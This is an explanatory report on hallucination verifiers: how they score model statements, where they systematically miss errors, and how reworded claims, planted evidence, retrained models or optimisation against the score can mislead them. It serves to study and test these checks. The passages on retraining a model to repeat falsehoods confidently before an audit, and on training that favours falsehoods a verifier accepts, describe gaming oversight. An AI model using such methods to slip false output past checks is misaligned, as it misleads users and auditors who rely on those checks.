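# Adversarial testing of hallucination verifiers and its limits

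## What is a hallucination verifier, and who might try to mislead it?

A hallucination verifier is an automated procedure that accepts or rejects statements written by a language model. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write some statements that are fluent but false. Companies use verifiers to warn readers about doubtful sentences and to hold back weak answers. Developers also use verifiers' scores to compare and train models. Other names for verifiers include detectors, fact-checkers, factuality metrics and judges. Adversarial testing means attacking a verifier with inputs chosen to make it err, so that its owner learns of the failures before somebody else exploits them.

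### Truth and support

In this report, a hallucination is a model's statement that is false (a failure of factuality) or that contradicts or goes beyond the source the model had to work from (a failure of faithfulness).

A statement can be true but unsupported by its source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had been selected as a candidate for mayor of London but didn't give the year of the election. A model's summary added "2016", which is correct but not supported by the article. A statement can also be faithful to its source but false. For their benchmark *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) made up a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A model asked where the Games took place according to the document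 would be faithful if it answered "Mars", even though that is false, and unfaithful if it gave the real location, Paris.

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "hallucination". Bang and colleagues limit it to output that conflicts with the input or the training data. By their definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Games. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, prefer one broad definition with an explicit reference, which might be a document, a database or a simulated world, and a rule for settling conflicts between references. In their opening example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no address. Someone working on summaries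 would mark that as an error, but someone working on general knowledge questions would not. A verdict of "hallucination" therefore means little until the verifier's owner has specified the reference, and improving the verifier does not correct a poor choice of reference.

Support from the source is still useful evidence that a claim is true. Maynez and colleagues tested summarizers in 2020 on 500 articles, with three annotators reading each summary. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the details that came from outside the article were wrong. The proportions may well differ for current models.

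### What verifiers take as input

Verifiers differ most in what they take as input, and the input largely settles who is in a position to mislead them.

Some verifiers ask the model the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) drew 20 further answers from the model and compared each sentence of the original answer with them. A sentence that the other answers repeat scores near 0, and one that they contradict scores near 1. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed semantic entropy in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. This method groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. It then computes −Σ p log p, where, in the simplest version, p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0,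 a split of eight and two gives 0.50, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib might sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes G12D, which would raise the entropy. Both methods can work from text alone, but they measure how consistent the answers are, which is only a proxy for whether they are true.

Another kind of verifier uses token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In an example from Manakul and colleagues, most of the probability after "Lionel Messi is a" may fall on "footballer", but after "John Smith is a" it spreads over many professions, and whichever one the model emits is likely to be wrong. Simple scores average the negative log-probabilities of a sentence's tokens or use only its least likely token. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026),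 in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, noticed that these scores ignore which words the probabilities belong to. A model divided between "big" and "huge" can produce the same numbers as one divided between "big" and "small", though only the second is uncertainty about a fact. When they added the identities of the candidate words, the mean AUROC (a measure of ranking accuracy, defined below) rose from 0.72 to 0.79 on three small open models and from 0.67 to 0.72 on GPT-4.1. The method works only where the model's provider exposes the probabilities.

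A verifier with deeper access can read the model's activations, or hidden states, which are the numbers each layer computes for each token. A linear probe converts these numbers, h, into a score between 0 and 1, σ(w·h + b), using learned weights w and a learned bias b. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. Adding small trainable components to the model raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) also covers probes that give a score before the model starts its answer. Outsiders cannot run probes on most closed models because their owners do not release the activations.

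When the model had a source, a verifier can compare the statement with it. Verifiers usually do this with an entailment model, a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) tests a method that needs less computation. It measures how much a sentence's likelihood under a language model changes when the source is removed. The likelihood tends to fall a lot if the sentence rests on the source and to change little if the sentence is invented. On RAGTruth, a benchmark with human annotations, this method reached an AUROC of 0.717 to 0.745. A large model judge and a fact-checker given the whole source both did better, but the method could run on about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation. All such checks test only whether the source supports a statement, so they can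 pass a false statement if the source is also false.

Retrieval-based verifiers split a long answer into single claims, search the web or a fixed collection of documents for evidence on each one, and compare the claim with what they find. *PASS-FC* (2025) repeats the cycle of search and checking until a review step stops it, and returns true, false or unverifiable. *DailyReport* (2026) grades reports written by AI search agents by the share of extracted claims that a web search confirms. The number of searches grows quickly, because a single sentence can yield tens of claims, as Obeso and colleagues point out, and each claim needs several searches.

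A model judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output. It receives the question and the answer, sometimes with a source, and otherwise relies on what it learned in training. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) had four judges grade the answers of three models. The best judge reached an AUROC of 0.844 on Llama-3-8B's answers to trivia questions, but only 0.651 on GPT-4o's answers to questions from the same set. Both models are old now, but a drop that large suggests that a judge's score on one model shouldn't be assumed to hold for another.

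The narrowest method is to look a claim up in an authoritative record. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, when the official list shows that Jon Fosse won. They also describe HALoGEN, a benchmark that breaks answers into small statements and checks them against external tools and databases. Such checks are hard to dispute when a record exists, but most sentences in an ordinary report have none.

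### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Most of these methods produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the verifier flags a statement. A miss is a false or unsupported statement that the verifier accepts, and a false alarm is a true and supported statement that it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

AUROC summarizes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination is scored as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct statement, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect verifier gets 1. Suppose two hallucinations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct statements score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier misses one hallucination and raises one false alarm. With a threshold of 0.35,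 it catches both hallucinations and still raises one false alarm. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds, and it does not depend on how common hallucinations are. As Bouke observes, anyone who deploys a verifier has to deal separately with the choice of threshold and how common hallucinations are.

Chauhan sets the threshold at the value that maximizes the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use a calibration set of prompts that the model answers correctly, and prove that, with high probability, the false alarm rate on new prompts stays below a chosen limit. Their theorem does not limit the miss rate, which is what matters to anyone worried about an adversary, and the calibration set could not provide such a limit because it contains no hallucinations.

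Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 claims, 100 of which are false. It catches 80 of the false claims and wrongly flags 45 of the true ones. An adversary then cuts its detection rate from 80% to 30%.

| | Before | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| True claims wrongly flagged | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Total flags | 125 | 75 |
| Claims accepted | 875 | 925 |
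| False claims among those accepted | 20 (2.3%) | 70 (7.6%) |

If a share π of the claims is false, the miss rate is m and the false alarm rate is f, then the false share of accepted claims is πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)). The attack raises m from 0.2 to 0.7 without changing π or f.

The operator's screen may not show that the verifier has been misled. The only visible change is a drop in flags from 125 to 75, which looks like good news. A better model that made only 38 errors in 1,000 claims would produce almost the same number with the verifier working normally, at 78 flags, of which 30 would be correct and 48 would be false alarms. To tell the two situations apart, someone has to check a sample of the accepted claims by other means.

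The 80% detection rate in the example is realistic. Obeso and colleagues tested the search-based pipeline that labeled their training data by planting errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The pipeline caught 729 of the 904 errors, or 80.6%. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the names, dates and other details they had left unchanged, so the 5% false alarm rate assumed above is optimistic.

### Four sources of adversarial pressure

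Security researchers describe an adversary with a threat model, which states what the adversary wants, what it knows, what it can change and what resources it has. Hallucination verifiers face pressure from four sources.

The most obvious adversary is a person who wants a false text accepted. This person controls the wording and content of the claim but cannot change the evidence or the verifier, and usually knows little beyond the verifier's verdicts. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveys 38 attacks on claims and finds that most assume this "black-box" position. In 22 of the attacks, the attacker alters characters or words in an existing claim, and in the other 16 the attacker writes new sentences. Verifiers that accept text from anyone are the natural targets. Those that depend on a model's repeated answers or activations are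 harder to attack this way, because the person does not write the model's answers.

A person who plants evidence changes what the verifier will find, not the claim itself. They need some idea of which claims will be checked and where the verifier searches, and a way to add or edit documents there. Almost anyone can publish a page on the open web, but far fewer people can change an official register. The same survey lists 13 attacks on evidence.

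Some people who might mislead a verifier can alter the model being examined, for example a company preparing its model for an outside audit or an intruder with access to the weights. Even with no knowledge of the verifier, they can inspect the model's probabilities and activations directly and retrain it to repeat a particular falsehood consistently and with high probability. Retraining changes the quantities that agreement, probability and activation checks measure. Farquhar and colleagues exclude this case from their claims. They write that semantic entropy does not directly address models that are confidently wrong because their training objective makes them mislead users systematically, and they ran no experiment on such models.

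The last source is a developer's use of the verifier to select answers or train a model, which can mislead the verifier without anyone intending it. The developer may generate many answers and keep the one with the least suspect score, or use the score as a training reward. Either way, the process favors whatever passes, including the kinds of false statements the verifier tends to accept. The process receives only scores, but over a very large number of trials it can change which answers survive and, in training, the model's weights. Bang and colleagues mention the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

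These sources can combine. Any human adversary who learns the verifier's design becomes more dangerous because they can build an attack around it.

### Eliciting a hallucination and misleading a verifier

Much of the research on "hallucination attacks" targets the model that writes the text rather than the verifier that checks it. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) rewords a question, keeping its meaning, so that the model answers it wrongly. For example, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" becomes a question about which number gives 24 when doubled. One language model proposes rewordings, a second rejects any that change the meaning, and the search keeps those that make a chosen wrong answer more probable. The tests used 347 multiple-choice questions that all the target models had answered correctly in their original wording. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically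 Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) applies the idea to models that answer from retrieved documents. The attacker can reword the query but cannot change the documents or the model, and faithfulness still fell by as much as 50% for GPT-5-mini.

An attack of this kind succeeds when the model writes something false or unsupported, whether or not a verifier would catch it. In the formula above, it raises π, the share of claims that are false, while an attack on the verifier raises m, the share of false claims that the verifier accepts. If rewording doubled the false claims in the example from 100 to 200 and the verifier worked as before, the operator would see flags rise from 125 to 200, and 5% of the accepted claims would be false. In this example, an attack on the verifier does more damage and reduces the number of flags. The rest of this report covers attacks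 on the verifier.

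## Which errors do verifiers miss when nobody is attacking them?

A verifier can't tell a false statement from a true one if its measurements of both are the same. A blind spot is a class of errors that a verifier systematically misses for this kind of reason. Blind spots come from the verifier's design, so they cause misses even when nobody is attacking it.

### Repeated answers and confident answers

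Chauhan's DECK taxonomy classifies hallucinations by which kind of verifier could have caught them, whereas most classifications describe what is wrong with the text, such as an invented name or a faulty inference. DECK sorts wrong answers by whether the model repeats them when asked again and whether it assigned their tokens a high probability. Each letter of the name stands for one of the four combinations.

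| | The wrong answer changes between samples | The wrong answer repeats |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: consistency checks and judges can detect it | Entrenched: only judges can detect it |
| Low token probability | Confabulation: all three can detect it | Knotted: probability checks and judges can detect it |

Confabulation is the easiest type of error to catch. A model that hasn't learned where an obscure painter was born might name a different town each time it is asked, with a low probability for each. A consistency check such as semantic entropy detects the disagreement, and a probability check detects the low probabilities.

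In Drift, the answers also change, but each one has a high token probability. That could happen when one early word determines which answer the model gives and makes the remaining words highly predictable, which raises the average token probability. A probability check accepts such an answer, but a consistency check flags it. In Knotted errors, the model gives the same wrong answer every time but assigns it a low probability, so a consistency check misses the error and a probability check catches it.

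Entrenched errors are wrong answers that a model gives repeatedly and with high probability. Chauhan gives the example of questions with a fixed form, such as "What is X's occupation?" When X was obscure, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash sometimes repeated a common answer, such as "politician", with high confidence. Consistency and probability checks can't distinguish such an error from a well-learned fact. A judge model can, because it compares the answer with what it has learned itself, but it will also fail if it has learned the same misconception.

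To test the taxonomy, Chauhan gave Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash 500 questions from each of four datasets. He applied 15 scorers to the answers: six that measure consistency, five that use token probabilities and four judges. On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B answered 205 of the 500 questions wrongly. The best consistency check flagged 142 of these errors, the best probability check flagged 147, and both flagged 119. That leaves 23 Drift errors that only the consistency check caught, 28 Knotted errors that only the probability check caught, and 35 Entrenched errors that neither caught. An operator who withheld every answer that either check flagged would still accept 17% of the errors.

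Chauhan uses the consistency score to decide which answers count as repeated, so a consistency check misses repeated errors by definition. The judges offer a real test of the taxonomy, because their scores play no part in defining the four types. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and other entities, 72% of the Llama-3-8B errors on which the judge and the consistency check disagreed were of the two repeated types, as the taxonomy predicts. The fit was looser on TriviaQA, where 40% of the disagreements concerned Confabulation, which both methods should detect.

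The next table gives the highest AUROC among the 15 scorers on each set and the kind of scorer that reached it.

| Question set | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.844, judge | 0.675, probability | 0.670, probability |
| PopQA (entities) | 0.770, judge | 0.802, probability | 0.787, consistency |
| HaluEval (chosen to provoke hallucinations) | 0.704, judge | 0.582, probability | 0.571, consistency |
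| SelfAware (unanswerable) | 0.587, consistency | 0.528, judge | 0.528, judge |

These figures are somewhat inflated, since Chauhan picked the best of 15 scorers using the same answers he evaluated them on. Even so, no kind of scorer does best in every case. On TriviaQA and HaluEval, the best score is much lower for the two stronger models, which Chauhan attributes to a larger share of their remaining errors being Entrenched. That seems plausible, because a model that gets 80% of trivia questions right has presumably stopped making the mistakes it was unsure about. But on PopQA the stronger models' errors were slightly easier to detect, so a model's strength can't be the whole explanation.

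### When the model is sure and the question has no answer

The results in the bottom row of the table are close to chance. If a model gives the same invented answer to an unanswerable question five times, each time with high token probabilities, the semantic entropy is 0 and both measures look the same as they would for a well-known fact. A judge has no correct answer to compare the invention with. Chauhan calls this the universal blind spot of verifiers that work from a model's output. On GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scorers had an AUROC below 0.5. One of them uses the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be true. Its AUROC dropped from 0.675 on trivia to 0.331, which means that the model tended to rate its fabrications above its acceptable answers. Combining scorers didn't help, as every weighting gave an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.61.

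Chauhan argues that all three families must fail here by construction. That is right for consistency and probability checks, provided that the model confidently repeats its answer. The claim is too strong for judges, because a judge only has to detect that the question has no answer. The judges in this experiment mostly failed to do so, but that doesn't show that every judge must fail.

Chauhan's measurements are also weaker than his argument. He counted an answer as acceptable only if it matched a list of hedging phrases, such as "I don't know", so an answer that carefully explained why experts disagree counted as a hallucination if it used none of them. Only 47 of GPT-4o's 500 answers passed, so the AUROCs have wide margins of error. He also sorted the answers by a consistency score. For GPT-4o and Gemini, this score was based on identical wording and was zero on every question, so it couldn't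 separate repeated answers from changing ones. The evidence that fabrications repeat comes mainly from Llama-3-8B, where 62% of the answers fell in the Entrenched cell and 27% in Drift.

A model's activations might still contain a warning when its output doesn't. To test this, Chauhan trained linear probes on Llama-3-8B's hidden states to predict whether its trivia answers were correct, then applied them to the unanswerable questions. At the last of the model's 32 layers, the AUROC fell from 0.74 on trivia to 0.43 on the unanswerable questions. There it was 0.63 at layer 8, with a 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.73 after correction for having tried four layers, 0.47 at layer 16 and 0.61 at layer 24. An intermediate layer may therefore hold some information that is lost by the time the model writes its answer. This justifies further study, but an AUROC of 0.63 is far from enough for a usable detector,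 and it comes from one small model and a set with only 36 acceptable answers.

### Benchmark scores that don't carry over

A verifier can score well on a benchmark for the wrong reason, and the score can then hide the errors it misses. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined ReDeEP, a detector that uses a model's attention and activations to estimate whether an answer relies on its source. ReDeEP had the best published results among detectors of its kind on RAGTruth, a benchmark that mixes answering questions, summarizing, and turning structured data into prose.

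Models hallucinate far more often on data-to-text tasks. The published figures imply that, of Llama-2-7B's 150 test answers for each task, 123 data-to-text answers contained a hallucination, compared with 52 answers to questions and 51 summaries. A rule that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else would therefore catch 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers (54%) and wrongly flag 27 of the 224 correct ones (12%). The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is (1 + detection rate − false alarm rate) / 2, which here gives 0.71. ReDeEP scored 0.73 to 0.75. When the researchers tested one version of it on each task separately, its AUROC was 0.64 for questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for data-to-text. They also found that a simple probe could identify data-to-text prompts from the activations without error, so a detector trained on the mixture could easily have learned to recognize the task instead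 of the hallucination.

The same team then tuned or trained five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. All five scored between 0.48 and 0.55. One of them was SAPLMA, a small classifier trained on hidden states. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, and SAPLMA was among the strongest, with an average AUROC of 0.81 on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions. The two results are compatible because *OpenHalDet* sets aside 60% of each dataset for training, so SAPLMA had already learned from answers of the same kind.

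Detectors that work from text have a similar problem. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested seven methods, five of which mark the exact words that a source doesn't support. It scores these five by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked words that are hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated words that are marked). The table compares a model trained on RAGTruth with GPT-5-mini, which received only instructions and was allowed to reason first.

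| Source of the summaries | Trained on RAGTruth | Prompted GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.835 | 0.541 |
| FaithBench | 0.323 | 0.387 |
| Zhou and colleagues' collection | 0.357 | 0.514 |

About 3% of the words in RAGTruth's summaries are hallucinated, compared with 47% in the Zhou collection. The trained detector had learned to mark very few words, and it did the same on the Zhou collection, so it missed many hallucinations. Another detector, PsiloQA, raised many false alarms where errors were rare, because 96% of its training examples contained a hallucination. The prompted model performed more consistently across tasks, but its results were seldom excellent.

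Faulty labels can also make a verifier look worse than it is. The prompted model completely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 passages that human annotators had marked. When Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort these misses, it classified 64% of them as annotator errors. Most of the rest were subtle, such as a generalization that went slightly further than the source. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so the 64% is only a rough estimate.

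Metrics that supposedly measure the same thing often disagree. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six families of hallucination metrics, from simple word overlap to a GPT-4 judge. On the five collections with human labels, the GPT-4 judge agreed best with those labels, with an average score of 0.74 and a range of 0.66 to 0.84. A classifier trained on dialogue scored 0.83 on one set of conversations and 0.49 on another, which was worse than chance. Two other metrics looked good on some collections only because they labeled every response a hallucination and most of the responses were. The study also used 37 language models of up to 70 billion parameters to test whether metric scores improve as models grow, and only the GPT-4 judge's scores did so consistently.

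Verifiers are therefore hard to compare across papers, even when the benchmark has the same name. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, report an AUROC of 0.977 on HaluEval, while Chauhan's best result with HaluEval questions was 0.704. But Chundru and Biswas trained a classifier on HaluEval's existing examples, with the source text available, and Chauhan had models write new answers to HaluEval's questions. *Mycelium* (2026) notes that a detector's score generally depends on where the answers came from, what the labels count as an error, and whether the test scores words, sentences or whole answers. On SciFact, a biomedical benchmark, Chundru and Biswas's detector had an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.915 on HaluEval.

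### What the text leaves out

Most verifiers check only the statements a text contains, so they can miss omissions. Suppose a summary of a drug trial reports that the drug relieved pain but leaves out that it damaged some patients' livers. Every sentence is true and the source supports each one, so a verifier that checks claims one at a time has nothing to flag.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how much harder omissions are to notice than contradictions or invented details. They took sound chains of reasoning about moral questions, each based on a picture and a short text, and edited them to remove a necessary step, add a contradiction or add an invented detail. Six models that can read images judged the chains. They caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the invented details, but only 30% to 68% of the omissions. People did no better.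 In a study with 800 participants, they noticed 69% of the contradictions and 39% of the omissions. Omissions are harder to find because the reader has to work out what should have been there, while a contradiction is visible in the text.

Asking the judge again doesn't solve the problem. The researchers gave a judge 50 chains of each type, five times each. It identified the contradictions every time, but it got 58% of the omissions wrong in all five runs. Some of these misses may be defensible because, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, a step can be so obvious that a good writer would leave it out.

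The judge's instructions made a large difference, however. With a generic prompt, it caught 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound chains. A prompt that described the types of error raised detection to 79% with no increase in false alarms. A prompt aimed at omissions reached 90%, but it also flagged half of the sound chains. The paper is inconsistent about which prompt produced the headline range of 30% to 68%, so that range shouldn't be taken as the limit of what these models can do. Whether the judge catches omissions depends at least partly on what its owner tells it to look for. By contrast, no change of settings will make a consistency check detect an Entrenched error.

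### A real case cited for something it doesn't say

A check can catch one kind of error in legal citations perfectly and still miss another. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving material fabricated by AI, all issued since a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks's organization, the Free Law Project, runs a free lookup service that compares a citation with more than 18 million in its records. If a brief cites a case that never existed, the service reports that it found no match.

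*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a real filing in which an attorney cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, 916 A.2d 1123, for the proposition that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. The citation passes a lookup because the case exists and the name, volume and page match. But the opinion contains no such holding. To discover that, someone has to obtain the opinion, find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the sentence in the brief. Hicks says that her organization's service confirms that a case exists, but that checking whether it supports the point takes a careful read.

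Several groups are trying to automate that reading. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes Mellea-LRC, which extracts each citation from a document, then checks whether it is authentic and whether it supports the text. Students tried it on 26 court filings that contained false citations, and it took about eight minutes per document. The announcement gives no miss rate or false alarm rate, so we can't tell how well the support check works.

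*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested 14 model configurations on real legal citations. Verma altered some by swapping in an unrelated case and others by changing only the page number within the same case. Each model received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page. The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages from the right case in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs. They tended to accept a page because it discussed the same topic. There was also the usual trade-off between catching errors and wrongly flagging valid citations. On court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged just 4% of the valid citations but caught 37% of the wrong pages, while GPT-4o caught 61% and wrongly flagged 35%. Legal analysts disagreed with 12% to 16% of Verma's labels, so some of the altered citations may still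 have supported the point, but too few to account for most of the misses.

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, report much better results, with up to 97% accuracy on 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court. But their models still had more trouble detecting missing support than outright contradiction, even when given the full opinion.

Giving the model search tools helps, but it produces many false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson built an agent around GPT-5 that could search legal databases, and it caught 84% of the errors they had planted in excerpts from briefs. Its F1 of 55% implies that only about four in ten of its flags were correct. It caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented holdings, but only 53% of wrong page references, partly because page numbers are hard to find without a subscription to a commercial database.

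A citation can pass both checks and still mislead a court if a later decision overturned the case. The case is real and the brief describes it accurately, but it is no longer good law. Catching this error requires a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each decision. Hicks's organization is still building a free one.

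## How can the wording of a claim or an answer mislead a verifier?

The errors described so far get past verifiers by accident, but someone who wants a false statement accepted can also look for wording that a verifier handles badly. Researchers measure this weakness by rewording statements whose labels they already know and counting how often the verdict changes. This count means little unless the reworded statements are valid tests.

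### What makes a test input valid

An adversarial input is valid if the tester knows its true label, the rewording doesn't change that label, and the result still reads like something a person might write. If rewording makes a false claim true, a verifier that accepts it is correct. A wrong verdict on a claim that has become gibberish shows only that the input was broken. In their survey of attacks on fact-checkers, Liu and colleagues also require attacks to preserve fluency and labels, so that failures reveal faulty reasoning and not just sensitivity to noise.

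A paraphrase can change the truth of a claim without looking suspicious. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the false claim "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2010". The evidence dates the film to 2007. Asked to reword the claim to get it past a verifier, the small language model Mistral-7B wrote a fluent sentence that gave the year as 2007 and added that some insiders put the filming in 2005. The verifier stopped refuting the claim, which a conventional count records as a successful attack even though the rewording had removed the false date. GPT-4.1's version cited insider reports but kept the year 2010, so the verifier was wrong to stop refuting it.

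To find out how common such false successes are, Cen and colleagues took 400 false claims from FEVER, a benchmark of short claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. The two models reworded each claim in five ways. The researchers then tried the results on two verifiers trained on FEVER, one built on Gemma-7B and one on the older model BERT. An automatic check split each original claim into its subject, relation, object and any details that affect its truth, such as dates, and tested whether the reworded version still implied all of them. The two success rates are

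raw rate = (1/N) Σ Fᵢ  and  valid rate = (1/N) Σ Fᵢ·Vᵢ,

where N is the number of claims the verifier refuted correctly before the rewording, Fᵢ is 1 if it no longer refutes claim i, and Vᵢ is 1 if the new wording still contains the original falsehood.

| Type of rewording | Written by | Verifier | Raw rate | Valid rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details weakened or removed | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | 78.4% | 0.3% |
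| Details weakened or removed | GPT-4.1 | Gemma-7B | 41.1% | 2.1% |
| Several linked statements | Mistral-7B | BERT | 90.0% | 15.1% |
| Several linked statements | GPT-4.1 | BERT | 57.1% | 51.7% |

When Mistral-7B weakened or removed details, the Gemma verifier changed its verdict on 294 of 375 claims, but only one of the 294 still contained the original falsehood. Removing a detail usually changes a claim. Without its year, the example becomes "Reign Over Me is an American film", which is true. GPT-4.1's linked statements are a more serious problem because they misled the BERT verifier on more than half of the claims with the falsehood intact. Mistral-7B has the higher raw rate on that test, but GPT-4.1's valid rate is more than three times as high.

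Common quality filters don't catch the invalid cases. Many studies require a minimum similarity score between the old and new wording, computed from numerical representations of the two sentences. When GPT-4.1 reworded claims by removing details, it appeared to mislead the Gemma verifier 154 times. Of these rewordings, 151 passed a similarity threshold of 0.65, but only eight kept the original claim. Cen and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 repair 40 invalid rewordings to restate the original falsehood, and only nine still misled the verifier. Their own validity check agreed with expert labels on 87.5% of a sample of 400, but about a fifth of the rewordings it approved were invalid by the experts' standard, so even the rates of valid successes may be somewhat high.

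Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, used simple rules to reword FEVER claims, sometimes preserving the meaning and sometimes deliberately changing it along with the label. Some systems lost up to 29 percentage points of accuracy. *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (2019) introduced scores that account for whether the attacker's claims are correct. According to Liu and colleagues, one of these scores scales an attack's average effect by the share of its claims that are grammatical and correctly labeled. Much later work has still reported the rate without this adjustment.

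### Misreading the claim

Wording can interfere with a verifier while it reads the claim, searches for evidence, or reasons about what it finds. The simplest tests target the reading step.

In *FactEval*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) made 17 kinds of small change to FEVER claims and left the evidence unchanged. Eleven affect words, for example by writing numbers out, replacing adjectives with synonyms, repeating a phrase or shuffling the word order. The other six affect characters, for example by swapping adjacent letters or replacing letters with similar-looking symbols. The researchers picked the places to change at random, without querying any verifier. The table shows how accurately three verifiers sorted the changed claims into supported, refuted and undecided. BERT had been trained on FEVER, Mistral-7B was given six worked examples, and Gemma-7B was given only instructions.

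| Change to the claim | BERT | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 83.8% | 77.4% |
| Numbers written as words | 81.6% | 81.8% | 74.7% |
| Adjectives replaced by synonyms | 81.4% | 81.2% | 74.3% |
| An empty truism added at the end | 80.3% | 77.5% | 74.1% |
| Adjacent letters swapped | 71.9% | 74.6% | 70.4% |
| Word order shuffled | 73.2% | 59.9% | 65.0% |
| Accented or look-alike letters (stronger setting) | 70.9% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
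| Digits and symbols for letters (stronger setting) | 48.7% | 43.0% | 50.9% |

Changes that a reader would hardly notice lowered the two prompted models' scores by only two or three points. The largest drops came from text that people would also struggle to read, which makes those tests the least valid. Some of the examples that Mamta and Cocarascu print are also invalid because the edits changed what the claims say. One character swap turned the year 1997 into 1979 while the label stayed "supported", and one synonym changed the title of a film.

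BERT's accuracy fell to between 81.4% and 81.8% on each of four kinds of edit: numbers written as words, synonyms, contractions and expanded contractions. Such different edits are unlikely to lower accuracy by nearly the same amount by coincidence, so some other difference between the original and altered test sets may explain part of the drop. Retraining BERT on altered claims raised its accuracy on the symbol substitutions from 49% to 77%, but didn't improve its accuracy on swapped letters.

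### Losing the evidence, or misjudging it

A verifier that reads a claim correctly may still search for the wrong thing. A survey by Liu and colleagues describes an experiment in which a model rephrased FEVER claims in conversational language. One search method then found 72.2% of the relevant Wikipedia pages, down from 90%. Other attacks in the survey replace the name of a person or institution with a rare alias or a general term. Using a general term can make the test unreliable, because a label assigned to a claim about Harvard may not be correct for a claim about "a university".

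In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite true and false claims with 23 persuasion techniques, such as slogans, appeals to popularity and vague wording. They measured the effects on search and on reasoning separately. To check whether rewriting had changed a claim's label (true or false), annotators judged 690 of the rewritten claims against the correct evidence without seeing the originals. The researchers dropped the eight techniques that preserved the label in at most 80% of cases. Among the remaining 15, fewer than 1.5% of the rewritten claims had switched between true and false.

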